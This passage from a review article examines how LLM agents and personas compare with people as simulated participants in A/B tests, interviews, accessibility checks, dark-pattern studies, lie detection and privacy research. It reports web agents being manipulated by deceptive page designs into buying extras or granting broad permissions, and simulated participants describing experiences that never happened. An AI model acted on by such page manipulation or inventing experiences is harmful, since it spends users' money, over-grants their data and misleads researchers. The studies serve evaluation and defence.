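Even with human participants, the formula can overestimate how many problems they will find, because it uses one average for all problems. Suppose half of a site's problems each affect 60% of users and the other half each affect 2%. The average is still 31%, but five people will find only about 54% of the problems because they will miss most of the rare ones. Cheap participants would be most valuable for finding rare problems, if they could run into them.

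### Simulated A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a page and compares what they do. The test can take weeks and needs many visitors. *AgentA/B* (2025) describes how to run one with agents. The experimenter supplies two working versions of the site, a task and a target mix of personas. The software generates the personas, divides them between the versions and checks that the two groups are similar, dividing them again if they are not. The agents then use the site, and the experimenter compares the results.

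Other systems don't have agents browse. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) built 935 personas from anonymised records of people's behaviour on a shopping platform. They showed each persona screenshots of both versions, asked it to rate each from 1 to 10, and predicted that the version with the higher average would win. They also report the result of an earlier system, SimAB, which uses invented personas. In *SimGym* (2026), by contrast, agents that can see the page browse online shops, and the system measures how often they add products to the cart.

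| System | Real tests | Correct direction | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimAB | 47 | 67% | 50% (coin toss) |
| *SimGym* | 50 shops | 77% | 51% (agents told only which product to buy) |
| Benomar and colleagues, clicks | 20 | 75% | 45% (same model, no persona) |
| Benomar and colleagues, subscriptions | 20 | 80% | 65% (same model, no persona) |

All of these beat a coin toss, which is better than the agents' record at finding usability problems might suggest. But that is a low bar, because if 70% of a company's redesigns fail, someone who always bets on the old version will be right 70% of the time. The samples are also small. For subscriptions, the model predicted three more of the 20 tests correctly with personas than without them. In the click tests, 15 of 20 predictions were correct, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

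Benomar and colleagues also made the task easier by leaving out tests with unclear real results, which reduced about 90 candidates to 40. They tried four ways of asking the question and report the best one as their main result. When personas saw only one version at a time, accuracy was 40% to 45%. With the best question format, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted 78% of the 40 results, but the larger Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 60%.

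The personas need to contain more than demographics. When Benomar and colleagues removed everything except demographics, accuracy on the subscription tests fell from 80% to 30%. *SimGym* reports a similar fall, from 77% to 44%, when its agents kept their shopping goals but not the description of what kind of buyer they were.

Even an imperfect prediction can help a company decide what to test first. Suppose 30 of 100 redesigns are improvements and the simulation gets the direction right 77% of the time, for good and bad redesigns alike. If the company keeps only the redesigns predicted to do better, it will keep about 39, of which 23 are improvements. The share of improvements rises from 30% to 59%, but the company discards seven good redesigns. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because many redesigns make little difference, and Benomar and colleagues consider their method least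 trustworthy for those. The method also can't replace a usability test, because it predicts which version will win but doesn't show what users found difficult.

### Simulated interviews

Researchers usually interview participants to find out why they did something. The five UX researchers in the *UXAgent* study rated the agent interviews 4.8 out of 5 for helpfulness, and one said that they could help with brainstorming. But the interviews are much weaker as evidence, because a model writes its answers from the persona and the log and can easily describe an experience that no one had.

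Kuric and colleagues found many such answers in the questions that followed their click tests. Simulated participants complained about slow loading, although they had seen only a still image, and praised icons that did not exist. When a task mentioned a family making plans, some called the page "family-friendly", though nothing on it was aimed at families. Real participants said they had found something only because they had noticed it during an earlier task, or admitted they had given up. A designer can learn from the real participants' answers how serious a problem is and where it came from.

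Sharma and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence on interviews. They asked people and personas what they thought a "Quick Add with AI" button in Walmart's shopping cart would do, and what would encourage or discourage them from using it. Both groups worried that it would add the wrong brand, preferred suggestions to automatic additions, and were unsure how it differed from an ordinary search. The personas' answers could be enough to make a designer rethink the button before any customer sees it.

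However, the personas sometimes assumed they knew how the button worked when people did not, a serious failing in a test of whether people understand it. The personas also gave tidy reasons for their hesitation, where people said things like "This feels strange". Sharma and colleagues were evaluating their own company's tool, and they compared general themes without counting how many individual comments matched. They recommend the tool for research before a human study, not as a replacement for one.

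Simulated users may be especially misleading when the product is itself a chatbot. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same AI assistant. The simulated users gave more information at the start than people did, objected less when the conversation went wrong, and often rated the assistant more favourably. An assistant that works only for patient customers who explain themselves well could therefore pass a test with simulated users. *Synthetic TLX* (2026), which uses agents to forecast how demanding people will find a task, concludes that agents are not ready to fully replace human participants.

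### Users with disabilities

Design teams often struggle to recruit disabled participants and may want to simulate them with persona prompts, which describe a person to the model but don't change the input it receives. Touir and colleagues included a colour-blind persona, David L., who had to filter products by colour. Unless the software also alters the image, the model playing David receives all the colours and has to imitate someone who can't tell some of them apart.

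Agents are not very good at pretending to have a limitation. Touir and colleagues counted cases in which an agent acknowledged a limitation and then did or said something that contradicted it. The rate of inconsistency was 45% without supervision and 0.8% with a supervising agent. This improvement does not show that the supervised agents had the difficulties a colour-blind shopper would have.

A more promising approach is to restrict the agent's input and actions. A researcher could shift the colours of the screenshot, allow only keyboard commands, or pass the agent the page's text one item at a time, as a screen reader does for a blind user. These restrictions could reveal that a button has no label or that the keyboard can't reach a menu. They still wouldn't reproduce the habits of an experienced screen reader user, who may skip quickly from heading to heading.

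Compliance with accessibility guidelines can't replace these users either. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) cites research showing that violations of the guidelines may not match the problems disabled people have. It also warns that designers can mistake a brief simulation of a disability for the experience of living with one, and that these simulations can lower their opinion of what disabled people can do. The tool it presents therefore gives designers a set of assumptions about how someone might use an interface, which they can inspect and edit, rather than speaking as a neurodivergent person.

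Jirásková lists accessibility among the tasks least suited to simulated participants, along with trust, emotion and long-term use. Agents can still help prepare for accessibility tests. *UXAgent* mentions a system called AXNav that turns written instructions for an accessibility test into a video of the steps, which a person can then review. If a team finds unlabelled buttons this way, blind testers won't have to spend session time reporting them.

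## Do agents fall for the deceptive designs that catch people?

In tests on shopping sites, agents fall for deceptive designs, overlooking hidden fees and buying extras that nobody asked for. This may seem surprising, since models took fewer wrong turns than people did in the usability study by Zhong and colleagues. Results differ on whether agents are deceived about as often as people or more than twice as often, and on whether the same designs deceive both.

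### The designs and their effect on people

Deceptive designs are common. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer protection agencies in other countries found at least one possible example on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined, according to *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Most of the examples below are patterns built to test people and agents in *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026). The last two types come from *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025).

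| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Preselection | The box for a $99.99 yearly membership comes already ticked |
| Hidden information | An extra fee appears only if the customer clicks a line of text |
| Trick wording | The two buttons read "I want no notification" and "I do not want no notification" |
| False hierarchy | The button for a paid trial is bright, and the one for refusing it is plain |
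| Confirm shaming | To refuse news alerts, the reader has to agree that world events don't concern them |
| Fake social proof | A notice claims that 99% of customers buy the protection plan |
| Disguised ad | An advertisement looks like the button that starts an order |
| Pop-up ad | An offer covers the page, and its close button is hard to see |
| Forced action | A message implies that visitors must download an app, above a faint link for continuing without it |
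| Urgency | A pop-up warns that a product will soon be gone for ever |
| Obstruction | Signing up takes one click, but cancelling takes a phone call |

Experiments have shown that several of these designs change what people do. Guo and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz in which patterns such as hidden information, trick questions and obstruction made people substantially more likely to sign up for services they didn't want. People with less education were more susceptible. In a 2023 experiment by Woon Chee Koh and Yuan Zhi Seah, countdown timers and low-stock messages increased purchases, especially among older consumers. Midas Nouwens and colleagues found in 2020 that removing the opt-out button from a cookie banner raised the consent rate by more than 20 percentage points.

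The cookie experiment compares a deceptive page with a more honest one, so it measures a treatment effect. Comparisons of people with agents usually report an avoidance rate, the share of encounters in which the participant does not do what the pattern pushes for. If 70% of people avoid a preselected insurance plan, some of the other 30% might have bought the insurance anyway. This matters less in a laboratory task, where participants are told to buy a particular jacket and have no reason to want insurance for it.

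### Three comparisons of people and agents

Guo and colleagues used 55 live websites, including Amazon and Domino's, with a browser extension that added a deceptive pattern to each page as it loaded. The 29 human participants thought they were in a simulated shopping study and did 10 to 20 tasks each. Of these participants, 25 believed the patterns came from the websites themselves. Five agents attempted all 313 tasks. People avoided the patterns in 67.5% of encounters, and the agents did so in 62.4% to 68.3%.

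For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites modeled on Amazon, Instagram and YouTube, each with a single dark pattern. They tested six agents and 22 people. Each person did half of the tasks alone and supervised an agent on the rest, so only about 11 people faced each pattern alone. People working alone avoided the patterns 72% of the time, averaged over all 16. Three of the agents avoided ten of the 16.

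Cuvin and colleagues got a very different result. They used 600 tasks on websites generated by a model and 100 on archived copies of real websites. Six agents attempted each task ten times, and 200 people recruited online made 600 attempts on the generated sites and 1,000 on the real ones. The deceptive patterns succeeded in 31% of people's attempts on the generated sites, but in 60% to 79% of the agents' attempts.

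| | Guo and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Cuvin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | Live sites with added patterns | 16 mock sites | Generated sites and archived real sites |
| People | 29 | 22 | 200 |
| Patterns' success on people | 33% | 28% | 31% generated, 33% real |
| Patterns' success on agents | 32% to 38% | 38% for three of the six agents | 60% to 79% generated, 55% to 71% real |

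People fell for the patterns at similar rates in all three studies, so the conflict between the studies is in their results for agents. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because each study used a different mix of patterns, and a few more preselected boxes would have raised any of the human rates. Sampling error can't explain the conflict. On the generated sites, GPT-5 fell for 71% of the patterns, 40 points more than people did, and 600 human attempts are enough to measure the human rate to within about 4 points.

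### Whether similar averages mean similar behaviour

Guo and colleagues suggest that agents can currently serve as a useful proxy for young, well-educated people who often shop online, like their own participants. They found no detectable difference in overall avoidance among the people and the five agents (*p* = .18). This means that if people and agents were all equally susceptible, chance alone would produce differences at least this large in 18% of such studies, but it doesn't show that they are equally susceptible.

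The published percentages imply about 300 encounters for people and slightly fewer for each agent. For Anthropic's computer-use agent, which had the lowest avoidance rate, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points worse than people to 3 points better. For the best agent, which used GPT-5, it runs from 7 points worse to 8 points better. These intervals treat every encounter as independent, but each person did many tasks, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

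To show that an agent is equivalent to people, a researcher would choose a margin in advance, such as 5 percentage points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference in avoidance rates falls inside it. Even if the two rates were the same in the sample, this would require about 675 encounters for the agent and 675 for the people.

The gap between people and agents also depends on the type of deceptive design, so differences in opposite directions cancel out in the average. This interaction was significant in the same analysis (*p* < .001). OpenAI's agent avoided disguised ads 84% of the time, compared with 60% for people, but avoided pop-up ads only 66% of the time, compared with 86% for people. A company that tested pop-ups with this agent would overestimate how often they catch its customers.

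Guo and colleagues compared people and five agents with one another on each type of deceptive pattern, and none of the 135 differences was statistically significant. This is weak evidence of similarity, because most of the comparisons rested on about 30 encounters each and the significance threshold had to be very strict to allow for so many tests. For example, people avoided preselected options 44% of the time and an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 13% of the time, but this 31-point gap wasn't significant. All five agents avoided preselected options less often than people did, averaging 25%, which suggests a real difference that the study was too small to confirm.

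### Which designs catch people and which catch agents

An agent could still be useful if it fell for deceptive designs at a different rate than people, as long as the order from most to least effective design was the same for both. A regulator could then use it to decide which designs to investigate first. Guo and colleagues and Cuvin and colleagues each tested an agent based on GPT-5, but used different software to control the browser. The tables show how often each type of pattern succeeded, with its rank in brackets, where 1 is the most successful.

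| Guo and colleagues | People | GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 82.4% (1) | 91.4% (1) |
| Preselection | 55.9% (2) | 63.3% (2) |
| Trick wording | 53.3% (3) | 57.1% (3) |
| Disguised ad | 40.0% (4) | 31.0% (4) |
| Confirm shaming | 14.7% (5) | 6.1% (7) |
| Pop-up ad | 13.8% (6) | 0% (8.5) |
| Fake social proof | 9.1% (7) | 6.7% (6) |
| Forced action | 8.3% (8) | 8.6% (5) |
| False hierarchy | 0% (9) | 0% (8.5) |

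| Cuvin and colleagues | People | GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 54.5% (1) | 62.5% (5) |
| Obstruction | 44.0% (2) | 95.9% (1) |
| Forced action | 33.8% (3) | 65.0% (4) |
| Misdirection | 23.3% (4) | 50.9% (6) |
| Urgency | 22.7% (5) | 76.8% (3) |
| Social proof | 17.7% (6) | 88.6% (2) |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, ranging from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. The formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a pattern's two ranks and *n* is the number of patterns. In the first table, the squared differences add up to 20.5, so the correlation is 1 − 123 ÷ 720, or about 0.83. In the second table, they add up to 42, so the correlation is 1 − 252 ÷ 210, or −0.2.

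The strong agreement in the first table comes mostly from the top four patterns, which are in the same order for people and GPT-5. The other five rarely catch anyone, so their order is mostly noise. The second table has only six patterns, so a correlation of −0.2 is easily compatible with no relationship. The other agents show the same contrast between the studies, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.93 for the other four in the first and −0.14 to 0.26 for the other five in the second.

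People and the agent differed most on social proof, which was the least effective type on people in the second study but nearly the most effective on the agent. Cuvin and colleagues give standard errors of about 2 points for people on each type of pattern, but they seem to have used all 600 human attempts as the sample size for every type. With around 100 attempts per type, the standard errors would be 4 or 5 points, still far smaller than the 71-point gap.

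The categories don't match exactly, either. Cuvin and colleagues count preselected extras and hidden fees as sneaking. Their misdirection category combines trick questions, confirm shaming and the visual tricks that Guo and colleagues call false hierarchy. Trick wording caught about half of the people in the first study and false hierarchy caught none, so an average for misdirection is a poor guide to either. The two studies roughly agree on sneaking, which works on most people and most agents.

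### Why agents did so much worse in one study

Cuvin and colleagues may have ended up with deceptive patterns designed to beat agents. Their generator had a model write a website and add a deceptive pattern. An agent then attempted the task, and its results served as a reward signal for making the pattern harder to avoid in the next round. Many such rounds would have tuned the patterns to agents' weaknesses, making a comparison between agents and people unfair.

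But the researchers ran only one round to avoid this. People checked the 1,990 candidate tasks and kept 600 that worked and weren't redundant. The patterns on archived real websites are a better check, because companies had designed them to work on people. They still succeeded on 55% to 71% of the agents' attempts, compared with 33% of people's, so the generator can't be the main explanation.

Some of the difference comes from the choice of agents. Cuvin and colleagues ran a smaller test of 60 tasks on the OpenAI and Anthropic computer-use agents that Guo and colleagues had also tested. The patterns succeeded 42% and 47% of the time, slightly above the 36% and 38% that Guo and colleagues found.

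However, the two studies treat failure differently. An agent that gives up before reaching the checkout can't buy the preselected insurance, so Cuvin and colleagues count it as not deceived. Guo and colleagues leave out attempts in which the participant never responded to the pattern. In Cuvin and colleagues' smaller test, OpenAI's agent failed 38% of the 60 tasks and Anthropic's failed 28%. Leaving out those failures would widen the disagreement between the studies, because it would raise the patterns' success rates to more than 60% for OpenAI's agent and more than 50% for Anthropic's.

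Task failures also complicate the results of Ersoy and colleagues, who tested six agents on four websites of their own, covering shopping, news, streaming and health. When a site contained a single deceptive pattern, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average, with rates from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern. Agent-E's low rate largely reflects its failure to complete tasks, since in 66% of its attempts it avoided the pattern but also failed the task. The researchers watched 50 recordings of such failures by the three weakest agents, and in most of them the agent had got stuck or never reached the pattern. The study did not test people, so it doesn't show whether agents fall for these patterns more or less often than people do.

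Agents are also hard to score when they ask the user for help. In the study by Tang and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five: bad defaults, trick questions, forced disclosure, forced registration and hidden information. These were also the only patterns that most people failed to avoid. OpenAI's agent also asked for confirmation in the study by Guo and colleagues, but there another model answered "yes" to requests for permission on the user's behalf. The same kind of agent can therefore look very cautious in one study and no better than people in another. For a simulated participant, automatic answers are more realistic in one respect, because a person shopping alone has nobody to ask.

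The difference between the tasks may be the main explanation. In the study by Guo and colleagues, fake social proof typically promotes something outside the task, such as a protection plan for a product. An agent that follows its instructions has no reason to buy one, however popular it looks. In many of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks, the pattern seems to apply to a choice the agent has to make anyway. When these researchers tried warning agents about social proof or urgency, they suggested that the agent "pick any other item that is not subject to the pattern".

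One task was to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged the shopper to secure Air Fryer B before it was gone. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed only a little reasoning, it dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose a different air fryer. When allowed much more, it closed the pop-up but later reasoned that "it could be a clue that it's a worthwhile product" and bought Air Fryer B. An agent told to find the best product may treat every claim on the page as evidence, while a person who has seen many such pop-ups would probably ignore this one.

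Some of the results from Tang and colleagues don't fit this explanation well. Their scarcity claims were also attached to products, and all six agents avoided them. But each pattern appeared on only one page, and the agents often took the first or cheapest option, so they might have chosen the product with the scarcity claim if it had been at the top of the list. A better test would attach the same false claim sometimes to an unwanted extra and sometimes to one of two products the agent has to choose between, and vary the order.

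Literal instructions can make agents look gullible as well. One of the sample tasks from Guo and colleagues is to order a pizza and "Keep all the other options as default". If the page has a preselected extra, an agent that buys it is arguably following instructions. The scoring for hidden information is also questionable, because it counts participants as deceived unless they click the text that conceals the information. A customer who doesn't click because they don't care about a small fee is scored the same as one who never noticed the text.

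### Page code and screenshots

The software that passes the page to the model can change which deceptive patterns work. Guo and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own software, which gave it only screenshots, and with an open-source tool called Browser Use, which drew boxes around the buttons in the screenshots and added elements of the page code. The model avoided the patterns at similar overall rates in both setups, but it had opposite weaknesses.

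| Avoidance rate | Claude Sonnet 4, screenshots only | Claude Sonnet 4, screenshots and code | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up ads | 66% | 93% | 86% |
| Disguised ads | 84% | 47% | 60% |

On one website, the designers made a pop-up's close button hard to see, but Browser Use drew a box around it. On another, a fake button had the word "Advertisement" in small print above it, and Browser Use drew a box around the button that left out the word. An agency using Browser Use to find misleading pop-ups would miss some that fool people, and an agency using the screenshot-only agent would miss many disguised ads.

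Giving agents more visual information doesn't consistently make them more or less susceptible to deceptive designs. Cuvin and colleagues gave the model GLM-4.5V either a text outline of the page or a screenshot with numbered elements. The deceptive designs worked on it 45% of the time with the outline and 65% with the screenshot. When Ersoy and colleagues added vision to three agents, two became more susceptible and one less.

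An agent that reads code can also do things a person can't. Ersoy and colleagues describe an agent that ignored a political advertisement when it was the only deceptive pattern on a news site. With three other patterns present, the agent opened several pop-ups at once, kept clicking things behind them, and pressed the "donate now" button. A human reader would have had to close the pop-ups first. A usability team would need a recording of the session to see that this was a false alarm.

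None of this explains why the main studies conflict, because both included agents that used labelled screenshots. But results about agents always depend partly on the software around them.

### Failing for different reasons

The same deceptive patterns may catch people and agents for different reasons. Tang and colleagues interviewed their participants after each task and compared their answers with the agents' written reasoning. People mostly failed because they were rushing or acting out of habit. One looked only for "anything that jumps out to me" and missed the hidden terms. Another created an unnecessary account because some websites require one before a visitor can post.

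The agents often noticed the deceptive design in their reasoning but continued without dealing with it. Two of them mentioned a preticked box for sharing personal information and left it ticked, one explaining that it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted that its shopping cart contained a duplicate item and went to the checkout anyway, whereas 70% of people dealt with the same problem. Removing the item would have taken an extra step that wasn't in the instructions. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an action, but the agents' behaviour is clear.

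Other agents made logical errors. In an example from Cuvin and colleagues, a website asked whether the user would "oppose not allowing" it to share their data. The model recognized the double negative as deceptive and worked out that opposing it meant allowing the sharing, but then chose "yes" to prevent the sharing. A person might well make the same mistake, but probably not after writing out a correct analysis.

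Recognising deception and resisting it are separate abilities. When Cuvin and colleagues asked GPT-5 to look for deceptive patterns, it found one in 69% of the tasks that contained them, but as a shopper it fell for 71%. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) examines agents as auditors, and good results in that role wouldn't show that they can stand in for the people being deceived.

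The reasons people and agents avoid a deceptive design matter because they predict what will happen when a designer changes the page. Some people avoid these patterns by reflex. A participant in the study by Guo and colleagues explained, "First I'm going to click on the second one". This works only while the second button is the one for refusing, so swapping the buttons may catch this person but not an agent that reads both labels. In the study by Tang and colleagues, GPT-4o avoided an emotionally manipulative product listing because it picked the first item at a reasonable price. The manipulation never came up in its reasoning, so moving that listing to the top might catch it. A person who had found the wording distasteful would still refuse.

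A test with an agent is therefore more informative when the agent falls for the design than when it doesn't. If an agent buys a preselected extra on a company's checkout page, people will probably buy it too, since many people fell for preselection in all of these studies. When the agent declines the extra, the company still doesn't know whether its customers would decline it too.

### Newer models and more vulnerable users

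The models in the three comparisons with people date from 2025 or earlier, and there are signs that better models won't necessarily be harder to deceive. When Cuvin and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, the deceptive patterns succeeded on roughly 40% of the smallest model's attempts and 74% of the largest model's. Part of this increase may be because the smallest model, like Agent-E, often failed before the pattern could work. It completed only 12% of the tasks, compared with 39% for the largest.

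*Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT6-Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, on the permissions it grants to websites. For example, an agent that needs to share one photo should grant access to that photo, not the whole library. When the page highlighted and preselected the broader permission, GPT6-Luna completed every task but chose the narrowest sufficient permission only 40% of the time. When the page only highlighted the broader permission, it chose the narrowest sufficient one 64% of the time.

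The other two models tested, both from the Qwen family, also did much worse when the page only highlighted the broader permission. The older one chose correctly 82% of the time on a neutral page and 40% with the highlighting. This is surprising because in the study by Guo and colleagues, a brighter button hardly ever worked on anyone. The nature of the choice may again explain the difference. The agent could refuse a protection plan and still buy the product, but it had to grant some permission to finish the task, and the broad one was sufficient. Wang and colleagues did not report how people do on the same pages, so their results don't show whether the newer model is more or less humanlike.

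The human participants limit these studies at least as much as the models do. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the participants' median age was 25 and the oldest was 37. In the study by Tang and colleagues, more than 90% had a university degree. The earlier experiments found the largest effects among older and less educated people, so designers should worry about them most.

Researchers could try giving an agent the persona of a 75-year-old who left school at 16. Guo and colleagues tested their agents without personas and leave open whether a persona would reproduce that person's susceptibility. A higher failure rate wouldn't show that it had, because a model could produce one by acting out a stereotype of a confused pensioner and clicking on everything. The agent would have to fall for the designs that catch real older people and avoid the ones that don't, and researchers can only check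 that by testing older people on the same pages.

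## Do simulated people judge lies, scams and privacy risks as people do?

Lies and scams work because people believe them, unlike many deceptive designs, which work because people overlook something. To stand in for people in this research, a model has to be about as trusting as they are and trust the same things. Models have often been much too trusting or much too suspicious, and a change of topic or instructions can switch a model from one to the other.

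### Truth bias

People are poor at spotting lies. Cohen notes in *Can AI detect when a person is lying* that they are right about 54% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. They also tend to believe what they hear, which researchers call truth bias and measure as the share of statements someone judges to be true. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) found that people judged 59% to 64% of statements to be true, depending on how they were asked, while the early models tested judged 67% to 99% to be true.

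In *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), David Markowitz explains that constantly doubting others would take a lot of effort and strain relationships. A model has no relationships to strain, so if it is trusting, it is probably for other reasons. It may have learned to trust from human writing, or from training that rewards agreeing with the user. Its trust may therefore disappear in situations where a person's would not.

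Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of real people. The studies used over 19,000 simulated judges. They varied the topic and length of the recordings, whether the model received video or only sound, how many of the speakers were lying, and the model's persona.

When speakers described their feelings about friends, Gemini believed 71.7% of them and was right 57.7% of the time. If half of the speakers were lying, it correctly judged about 79% of the truths and 36% of the lies. This resembles human truth bias but is stronger. When speakers denied cheating in a game, however, Gemini judged more than three quarters of them to be lying. In one of these studies, it correctly judged 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths.

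Overall accuracy can hide a difference this large because it depends on the base rate, the share *p* of speakers who are lying. Accuracy is *p* × (accuracy on lies) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy on truths). The table applies this formula to Gemini's results and to a hypothetical typical person who, when half of speakers are lying, believes 60% of them and is right 54% of the time. That person correctly judges 44% of lies and 64% of truths.

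| Share of speakers who lie | Gemini's accuracy | Typical person's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 54% |
| 25% | 36% | 59% |
| 10% | 26% | 62% |

Gemini distrusts almost everyone, while people trust most speakers, yet Gemini looks like a good substitute for a person when half the speakers are lying. The difference shows up only when most speakers are honest, as they usually are in real life. Markowitz and Levine saw this with longer interviews, which people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. Gemini judged 42.7% of them correctly, according to Cohen, and its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the researchers made lies as rare as they are in everyday life.

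Personas made no meaningful difference to Gemini's accuracy or bias, even when one was an FBI agent and the other an undergraduate. The similar accuracy may be realistic, since professionals are also bad at detecting lies. But these descriptions produced neither a wary investigator nor a trusting student for a researcher who wanted to compare the two.

### Newer models and better lie detectors

Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) collected 39,200 judgments from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models read 700 statements, such as hotel reviews and court testimony, and each prompt contained the principles of one of seven theories of deception. On average, the models correctly judged 61% of the truths and 45% of the lies, almost the same rates as for the typical person above.

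However, this human-like average combines judges that were nothing like people. According to one of the theories, people assume honesty by default, and according to another, liars avoid details that someone could check.

| Theory in the prompt | Accuracy on truths | Accuracy on lies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assume honesty by default | 88.7% | 12.8% | 57.9% |
| Liars avoid checkable details | 39.4% | 78.3% | 55.2% |
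| Average of all seven | 61% | 45% | 54.6% |

The theory in the prompt hardly changed how well the models distinguished lies from truths, but it largely determined whether they tended to believe or disbelieve. A researcher could therefore get almost any level of trust by choosing the instructions. The study doesn't show how trusting these models are without a theory, because every prompt contained one.

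It also includes a set of interviews about cheating in which 84% of the students were telling the truth. Models with the theory of default honesty judged these interviews correctly 74% of the time, by far the best result of the seven but worse than believing every student.

Models that reason before answering can be much less likely to judge a review genuine. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) had eight models classify 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. Averaged over three prompts, GPT-4.1 judged 91% of the reviews genuine and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 45% genuine. When the prompt mentioned that a review might be deceptive, OpenAI's o3 correctly classified 74% of the genuine reviews and 75% of the fake ones.

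o3 is therefore fairly good at detecting lies but a bad substitute for customers. Suppose a travel company used o3 to estimate how often visitors would believe fake reviews on its website. Out of 100 fake reviews, o3 would classify 25 as genuine, while the typical person would believe 56. The company would underestimate the problem by more than half.

More accurate lie detection would make models worse stand-ins for people. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 3,653 computer models trained or prompted to detect lies in text. The models averaged 74.4% accuracy, about 20 points better than people usually do, and language models were no better than simpler statistical methods. To stand in for people, a model would need to make more mistakes and believe the same liars that people believe, so a company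 can't find a suitable one by picking the model with the best score on a lie detection test.

### Privacy and security choices

People often say that they care about privacy and then give their data away, for example to save a few seconds. A simulation could therefore reproduce what people say about privacy without reproducing what they do. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?*, built SP-ABCBench to test both. It contains 30 tests based on 15 earlier studies of people:

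- Four attitude tests compare answers to questionnaires about privacy and security.
- Eleven behaviour tests compare choices in experiments, such as whether people reveal more on a casual-looking website than on a professional one.
- Fifteen coherence tests check relationships, such as whether people who worry more about privacy also see more risk in sharing their data.

Each test gives a score from 0 to 100. The twelve models averaged between 50 and 64, with GPT-4.1 lowest and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite highest. Li and colleagues describe this as moderate alignment with human results. They also report scores above 95 on some behaviour tests, but the behaviour scores don't measure alignment very well.

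The score depends on *r*, the ratio between the results in two conditions. If 70% of simulated participants reveal a secret on the casual website and 50% do so on the professional one, *r* is 1.4. An *r* above 1 means the effect is in the same direction as in the human study, and the score is then 50 + 50 × ln(*r*) ÷ ln(100), capped at 100. When *r* is at most 1, the score is 50*r*.

| Casual website | Professional website | Ratio | Score |
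|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 40 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 50 |
| 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 54 |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 65 |
| 63% | 1% | 63 | 95 |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 100 |

This formula does not include the size of the human effect. If the real human figures were 70% and 50%, a simulation that matched them exactly would score 54, one that showed no effect would score 50, and one that greatly exaggerated the effect could score 100. The formula gives higher scores to larger ratios, even though Li and colleagues describe several of the tests as rewarding closeness to the published ratio.

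In one of Li and colleagues' examples, simulated participants came to a sign-up page and could give real or fake information. Without a link to a privacy policy, none of the 100 participants gave real information. With the link, 79 did. Li and colleagues say this closely matches the published effect. Because the ratio of 79 to 0 is infinite, the formula's cap would give this result full marks, even though at least some real people would probably give real information without the link.

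The formula for the control paradox, the finding that people reveal more when they can decide what gets published, seems to be inverted. As printed, it divides disclosure under low control by disclosure under high control, so a simulation that reproduced the human result would get a ratio below 1 and lose points. This may only be a printing error. The researchers checked whether their rankings would hold if the scoring changed, but they varied the formulas for the attitude and coherence tests, not this one.

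The other two formulas do compare simulated results with human ones, so their scores are easier to interpret. An attitude score is 100 × (1 − |*d*| ÷ 2), where *d* is the difference between the simulated and human averages in standard deviations. When given only demographic personas, models averaged 65.9 on these tests, which implies a typical error of about 0.68 standard deviations. That is nearly twice the error of the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested on other questions. The coherence scores had a median of 76 but a mean of 59, because models reproduced many relationships well and got others badly wrong.

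Even a perfect behaviour score would be weak evidence about what people do, because the simulated participants chose from lists of actions. In one scenario, the agent read in its prompt that it had shoplifted something and had to say whether it would admit this in a questionnaire. People in the original kind of study have a real secret, unlike the agent, and may feel embarrassed about it.

### Personas built from past privacy choices

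Some answers changed a lot depending on how Li and colleagues described each simulated person. One kind of persona included the person's general approach to privacy, while the model wrote the other kind with the topic of the particular test in mind. When asked whether they shredded or burned personal documents before throwing them away, 61% of the simulated people with general personas gave the highest possible answer, compared with 99% of those with topic-specific personas. Of the 759 with general personas, 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. Only one with a topic-specific persona mentioned lacking the equipment.

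The more specific persona was worse here because the model generated it. When the model was prompted to write about someone's privacy habits, it described people with excellent habits. A designer who used these personas might conclude that an office doesn't need a reminder to shred documents.

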